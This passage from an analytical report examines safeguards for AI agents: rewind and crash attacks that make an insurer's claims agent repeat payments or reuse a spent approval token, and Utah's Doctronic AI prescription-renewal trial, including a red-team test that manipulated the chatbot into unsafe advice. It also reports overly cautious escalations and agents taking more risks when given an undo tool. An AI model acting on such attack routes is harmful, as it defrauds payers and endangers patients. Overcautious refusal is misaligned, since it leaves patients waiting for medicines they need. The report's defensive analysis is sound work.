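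If the insurer pays repair firms directly, a dishonest firm could offer an invoice-checking service that crashes the agent after each payment. If the agent pays again each time it restarts, four crashes would increase a €4,000 payment to €20,000, and each transfer would look normal in the bank's records.

Restoring a checkpoint can also bring back a used approval. Suppose a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data and the agent receives a token that is valid once. After the deletion, an employee rewinds the agent to when it still had the token and tells it to delete another customer's data. The second deletion succeeded in both attempts when the server checked only that the token was genuine, but failed when the server kept its own list of used tokens. The insurer should therefore store the record of used approvals where a rewind can't change it.

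Zheng and colleagues' proposed remedy, ACRFence, logs every irreversible call outside the agent. After a restore, a second model compares each new call with the log. If the agent repeats a payment, ACRFence returns the old result without paying again. If the recipient has changed, it blocks the call until someone explicitly starts a new branch of the task. Zheng and colleagues had not evaluated ACRFence itself, and the second model could misjudge a call or be manipulated by an attacker. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) later tested how five frameworks handle checkpoints and restarts, and provided a fix for the component that saves checkpoints.

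For claims, a simpler fix might be enough. The insurer's software, not the model, could build the reference from the claim number and the payment number, such as "claim 1042, payment 1". A restored agent would then submit the same reference, and the payment system could reject the duplicate. A second instalment would need its own payment number, which a handler or a fixed payment schedule could supply.

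### Delay and carelessness

The strongest objection to holds is that they harm people who need a quick decision. A policyholder without running water may not be able to wait until tomorrow, even if the hold benefits the insurer overall. The insurer can often reduce this harm by making part of the decision final. It could pay €500 immediately for an emergency plumber and hold the other €3,500 for a day, which puts only €500 at risk if the claim is false. But a partial payment may not be much help to someone who needs the full amount at once.

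Delaying an agent's decision can help the person it affects. If a benefits office waits two weeks before carrying out its agent's decision to end someone's payments, and keeps paying in the meantime, the recipient has time to object. The office bears the cost of the delay, which it can usually afford better than the recipient can. But if the agent refuses an application, there are no existing payments to continue, so a long delay only postpones the appeal.

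The other worry is that being able to undo actions makes agents and human reviewers less careful. There is some evidence of this for agents, since Zhao and colleagues found that older models took more risks when they had an undo tool. STRATUS is designed to make repeated attempts, and it retried at least five times in more than 30% of its problems. That is reasonable for a broken server, but a claims agent can't keep sending a policyholder new decisions until one works. Human reviewers may also approve actions more quickly if they believe a colleague can fix mistakes later, though this has been studied less.

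For this reason, the insurer should be careful with undo, but still include it. It can keep the tool in separate software and not mention it to the agent, so that the agent has no reason to rely on it. It should also rehearse recovery with realistic cases. If staff can fully restore only 60 of 100 test cases, the insurer shouldn't let the agent act alone on the assumption that mistakes are reversible.

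## Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

Since December 2025, people in Utah have been able to ask an AI system built by the start-up Doctronic to renew a prescription. The state waived some of its licensing rules so that the company could run the system. In the first phase, a physician approves each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. The plan is to drop that step later, but the results published so far are too weak to justify it. They come from Doctronic's own physicians, who judged each case on information that the AI had collected.

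### The waiver

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024, partly to let companies test AI products under relaxed rules. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office can relax a rule only if the agency that regulates the industry agrees. For Doctronic, that agency was the Division of Professional Licensing.

The contract is the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). All three parties signed it in October 2025, although it is titled a draft. For 12 months, the Division won't act against Doctronic for letting software authorise renewals without a licence. It also won't discipline a clinician who is named as the prescriber and relied on the AI without dealing with the patient, so a renewal can carry the name of a physician who never looked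 at it.

Under the waiver, privacy law still applies, injured patients can still sue, and the office can end the agreement at any time for any reason.

Utah can't waive federal law. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that state and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had signalled it didn't plan to intervene. So the trial can continue, but nobody has settled whether the FDA has authority over it, and the agency could still intervene.

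### From identity check to pharmacy

Under the agreement, a renewal works like this:

1. The patient creates an account, and an outside company verifies their identity.
2. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The AI reads the drug and dose and checks that the name matches.
3. Doctronic looks the patient up in Surescripts, a network that holds prescription and dispensing records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, a physician takes over.
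4. The AI interviews the patient about the drug, including why they take it, whether it works, side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health.
5. The AI applies clinical guidelines and either approves the renewal or escalates the case to a physician.
6. An approved renewal, for 30, 60 or 90 days, goes to the pharmacy with a notice that an AI issued it. The pharmacist can refer it to a Doctronic physician.

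Medical Economics' *Utah lets AI refill chronic prescriptions in state-backed pilot program* (2026) gives the price as $4, with a free video visit for patients whom the AI doesn't clear.

The AI can renew only drugs that a licensed clinician has already prescribed. It can't change the treatment or renew controlled substances such as opioids. Mello (2026), in *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, counts 192 permitted drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, and calls the safeguards meaningful.

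The photograph and the interview answers come from the patient, who usually wants the renewal. Surescripts is a good check on them because the patient doesn't control it. But it might not show that a doctor told the patient last month to stop taking the drug, or that the patient buys ibuprofen without a prescription. Ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding for someone on apixaban, a blood thinner on the permitted list, so the AI has to ask about it and the patient has to answer accurately.

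A patient has less reason to lie than a dishonest insurance claimant, because a wrong renewal would hurt the patient. Patients still forget things, and some will play down a symptom because they're afraid of losing a drug they rely on.

### The three phases

| Phase | Patients | Physician review | New measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy | AI approval rate, physician agreement, successful transmission |
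| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards | How often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month, plus a quarterly analysis of escalated cases | Patient satisfaction, speed |

The only numerical conditions for moving to the next phase are the patient counts. The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure but sets no score it must reach. In April, the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) added that the system must show consistent safety in phase one before phase two begins, but it also set no threshold.

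Some of the measures are also hard to interpret. A higher approval rate could mean that the AI has improved or that it has become lax. If pharmacists refer few renewals to a physician, the renewals may be sound, or the pharmacists may be too busy to check them carefully.

The biggest change comes between phases one and two. Physicians still review every decision in phase two, but by then the prescription is already at the pharmacy, so they can only try to reverse a wrong renewal. In phase three, they won't review most renewals. The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen objects in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that human review in such designs becomes "episodic rather than continuous".

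Press accounts describe the phases differently. Medical Economics reports that physicians review 250 renewals in each class of drug, which would make phase one much longer. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that phase two checks 10% of cases, which would be far weaker than reviewing all of them. The office can amend the plan in writing, so the terms may have changed since the signing.

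### The first five months

The state published results for the first five months in May 2026. Fierce Healthcare reports these figures:

| AI's decision | Share of cases | Physicians' view |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | 72% | Agreed with 91%, and asked for more information about the rest |
| Don't renew, and escalate | 28% | Agreed with 69%, and found 31% overly cautious |

Together, these imply that the first physician agreed with the AI in about 85% of cases (0.72 × 0.91 + 0.28 × 0.69).

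When the first physician wanted more information about a renewal, a second one reviewed the case. In 97% of the recommended renewals, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. This figure is biased upward because the second physician saw only the renewals that the first had questioned, so the second review could raise the approval figure but never lower it. If second physicians had also reviewed the 91% that the first had not questioned, they would probably have questioned some of those too.

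The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's Medical Licensing Board, describes the same result as reviewers agreeing with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This is reassuring about ordinary judgement calls, but it doesn't show that the AI was right when everyone agreed, because the physicians judged the renewals on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient never mentioned the ibuprofen, the AI and both physicians could all approve the apixaban.

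Reports of these results give percentages but not the number of cases, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. If there had been 250 requests, for example, the AI would have recommended 180 renewals. The first physician would have questioned about 16 of them, and about five would have satisfied neither physician. Even if none of the 180 harmed anyone, the true rate of serious harm could be as high as 1.7%.

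About three months into the trial, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic used a published medical risk scale to rate disagreements between its AI and its physicians, and the ratings ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". The company therefore supplied the AI, the reviewers and the ratings. The absence of incidents also reflects the AI and a physician working together, and Doctronic has to report an injury only if it learns of one.

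The state has since started an independent evaluation, but no findings appear to be public as of December 2026. The office wrote on its status page that it didn't yet have robust evidence of benefits because most of those measurements come in later phases.

Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals in response to the overly cautious escalations. That would help patients who had to wait unnecessarily. If the AI approved all the renewals it had been too cautious about, its approval rate would rise from 72% to about 81%. But the five-month results come from the more cautious version, so Doctronic should repeat at least part of phase one after such a change.

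### Whether the trial has left phase one

Doctronic probably hasn't moved to fully automated refills yet. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in July that the company expected to do so soon, but that physicians were still reviewing every order. Fierce Healthcare still placed the trial in phase one about seven months after the January announcement. Neither the state nor Doctronic appears to have announced a move since.

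The agreement's 12 months ended in late October 2026. Doctronic could ask for one extension of up to a year, but it isn't clear from public documents whether it got one.

If each of the 1,000 patients in phase two made one request and the AI performed as it did in the first five months, it would send about 720 renewals to pharmacies, including about 22 that neither physician would have approved on the information available. Physicians would find those 22 after they had been sent. In phase three, when physicians would review only a 5–10% sample, they would probably find one or two of them.

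### The Medical Licensing Board's objections

The Medical Licensing Board, which advises the state on licensing doctors, learned about the trial only after it had gone live. Deseret News (2026) reports that this happened in December 2025, before the public announcement. The board's chair, Alan Smith, summed up the state's message in an interview with The Philadelphia Inquirer: "And no, you don't have a say in it." The board objected in a letter dated 20 April, although the Inquirer dates the objection to March.

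In that letter, signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended suspending the trial immediately. The board argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, adjust the dose if necessary and look for side effects and new interactions. Without these checks, a patient could spend months or years on a drug that no longer suits them.

The American Medical Association objected more broadly. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Fortune (2026) that clinical decisions without appropriate physician oversight put patients at risk.

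The state refused the board's request the next day. It said the trial already met the standard of care because several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and a physician was still approving every renewal. It also invited the board to examine the data and future proposals.

This is a good answer for phase one, but the board is mainly worried about what happens when physicians stop approving each renewal, and the state will need a different argument by then. The board also weakens its case by comparing the AI with a careful reassessment that many patients don't get. In many clinics, a covering doctor works through a queue of refill requests without looking closely at each one.

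### The dispute over health records

Critics also objected that the AI isn't required to see a patient's full health record. Surescripts might show that a patient collected metformin every month, but it doesn't include the blood tests that show whether the patient's kidneys still work well enough to take it safely.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* of 6 May 2026 sets out three options. Under a hard requirement, Doctronic could renew a prescription only if it retrieved the patient's record or the patient agreed to a free telehealth appointment. Under a soft requirement, it would recommend one or the other and note the reason if the patient declined. The third option was to change nothing.

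The office chose the soft requirement because a hard one might exclude people without a regular doctor, who may benefit most from the service. By one estimate, they make up about 22% of adults in Utah. The office also argued that human prescribers often lack the full record. Utah already lets pharmacists give some emergency refills without the prescriber's authorisation.

The office admits that this comparison isn't a complete defence. A pharmacist may know the patient and an emergency doctor can examine them, but Doctronic's AI can do neither. It also handles long-term conditions, for which old test results matter most.

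The memorandum also argues, less convincingly, that a full record would add little safety because the permitted list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But a few pages later, it proposes requiring up-to-date laboratory results for apixaban and two similar drugs, and a blood test for the blood pressure drug chlorthalidone. For these drugs at least, a soft requirement for the record makes sense only if the hard requirement for tests is in force.

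The memorandum also proposes removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list and banning automatic renewals of short steroid courses. The later slides for the board mention one removed drug, better access to records and a clearer process for certain drugs. They don't give enough detail to show whether Doctronic adopted every safeguard.

### The red-team test

In March 2026, outside security testers reported that they had manipulated Doctronic's chatbot into producing unsafe medical advice. Doctronic replied that text from its chatbot can't authorise a prescription. The state concluded that the trial's guardrails make harm to typical users much less likely, and that hard stops prevent the system from dispensing controlled substances without authorisation.

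For controlled substances, the company's answer is convincing as long as ordinary software enforces the list. Even if a patient talked the model into recommending an opioid, the software would block the order. The state's assurance about typical users is less relevant, because the testers were examining what an unusual user could do.

The answer is also incomplete because the AI's conclusion is supposed to lead to a prescription when the drug is on the list. A patient who misleads the AI about side effects or other medicines doesn't need to break any rule to get one, so ordinary lying has much the same effect as prompt injection.

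The other concern is that false statements from a manipulated conversation could end up in the notes a physician reads. When the AI escalates a case, the physician may start from the AI's summary. A false statement that the patient tolerates a higher dose might look like a clinical finding in a tidy summary, and automation bias makes the physician less likely to question it.

Escalation to a physician can even increase the danger. The AI can renew about 190 drugs and can't change a dose, while a physician can prescribe much more widely. A patient can ask for a physician at any point, so someone who had planted false notes could choose to send them to a physician.

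Patients lied to doctors long before AI. A physician who talks to the patient has a fair chance of noticing a lie, so the risk is greatest when the physician only reads the file. As with the insurer's approval card, Doctronic could reduce that risk by keeping the AI's summary separate from the patient's own words and the Surescripts record.

### Which safeguards are outside the model

| Safeguard | Does it depend on the model's judgement? | What it can miss |
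|---|---|---|
| Identity check by another company | No | False answers from the right person |
| Surescripts lookup | Not for the record itself | Test results, medicines bought without a prescription, advice to stop |
| List of permitted drugs | Apparently not | A drug on the list that no longer suits the patient |
| Interview and automatic escalation | Yes | Anything the patient hides or the AI doesn't ask about |
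| Monitoring by a second model | Yes | A false story that convinces both models |
| Physician approval in phase one | No | Errors in the information the AI collected |
| Pharmacist | No | Problems that don't show up in the pharmacy's records |
| 30- to 90-day supply | No | Harm within that period |

The plan removes the physician's approval, which is the strongest of these checks on an individual patient. The remaining outside safeguards mostly limit who can get a drug and how much, and do less to establish whether the patient should still be taking it.

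### What can be reversed after a wrong renewal

A wrong renewal is easy to cancel until the patient collects the drug. After that, it could cause irreversible harm, such as a bleed from apixaban or a dangerous heart rhythm from flecainide.

The limit on supply helps with slow harms. A patient on a dose that is slightly too high might go 90 days before anyone checks the dose again, but not several years. The limit helps much less with a dangerous drug interaction, which could injure the patient in the first week.

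Correcting a bad renewal also depends on somebody noticing it. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that Doctronic doesn't alert the original prescriber to a renewal, although the refill shows up in Surescripts. The doctor who knows the patient best may therefore not know there is a renewal to object to. The agreement exempts the AI from the telehealth rule on keeping a medical record and giving the patient access to it. Doctronic has to log the AI's decisions, but a hospital treating the patient for a reaction might not have that log.

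Money is the only remedy for some injuries, and it was uncertain whether patients in the trial could get it. In May, the office found that Doctronic's terms of service denied liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. It proposed removing the denial and lifting the cap for renewals in the trial. Doctronic says it has an AI malpractice policy, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*. In the same report, Stanford law professor Michelle Mello notes that courts haven't yet worked out who is liable for this kind of mistake.

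Not renewing a prescription can also cause irreversible harm. Someone who runs out of apixaban while waiting for a physician could have a stroke. The 31% of escalations that physicians found overly cautious therefore carry some risk, which the free video visit reduces if it happens soon enough.

A short hold before dispensing would probably make phase two much safer. Many people ask for a renewal while they still have tablets left, so the pharmacy could wait a day before dispensing to them while a physician reviews the case. People who had run out could get a few days' supply immediately. Physicians would do no more work than the agreement already requires in phase two, but they could still stop a wrong renewal.

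### New pilots before the first results

Mello, listed in Utah's slides as one of the state's advisers on healthcare AI, warns in the Stanford report about "scope creep", in which a state approves one limited use of AI and soon has many more. Utah has already allowed another company, Legion Health, to renew prescriptions for some psychiatric drugs, and there are about 40 further proposals, according to the slides.

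In October 2026, the state added three pilots. They cover first prescriptions for acne, further prescription refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). Vaidya (2026) reports in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* that these could eventually provide medication and care plans without human review. Stevens (2026) reports in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* that this time the state announced outside evaluators along with the pilots. This is an improvement on the renewal trial, whose early data came from the company's own physicians.

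First prescriptions are still a larger step than renewals. With a renewal, a clinician has already chosen the drug, the patient has already taken it, and Surescripts can confirm both. An AI that starts a patient on an acne treatment has no such history to rely on.
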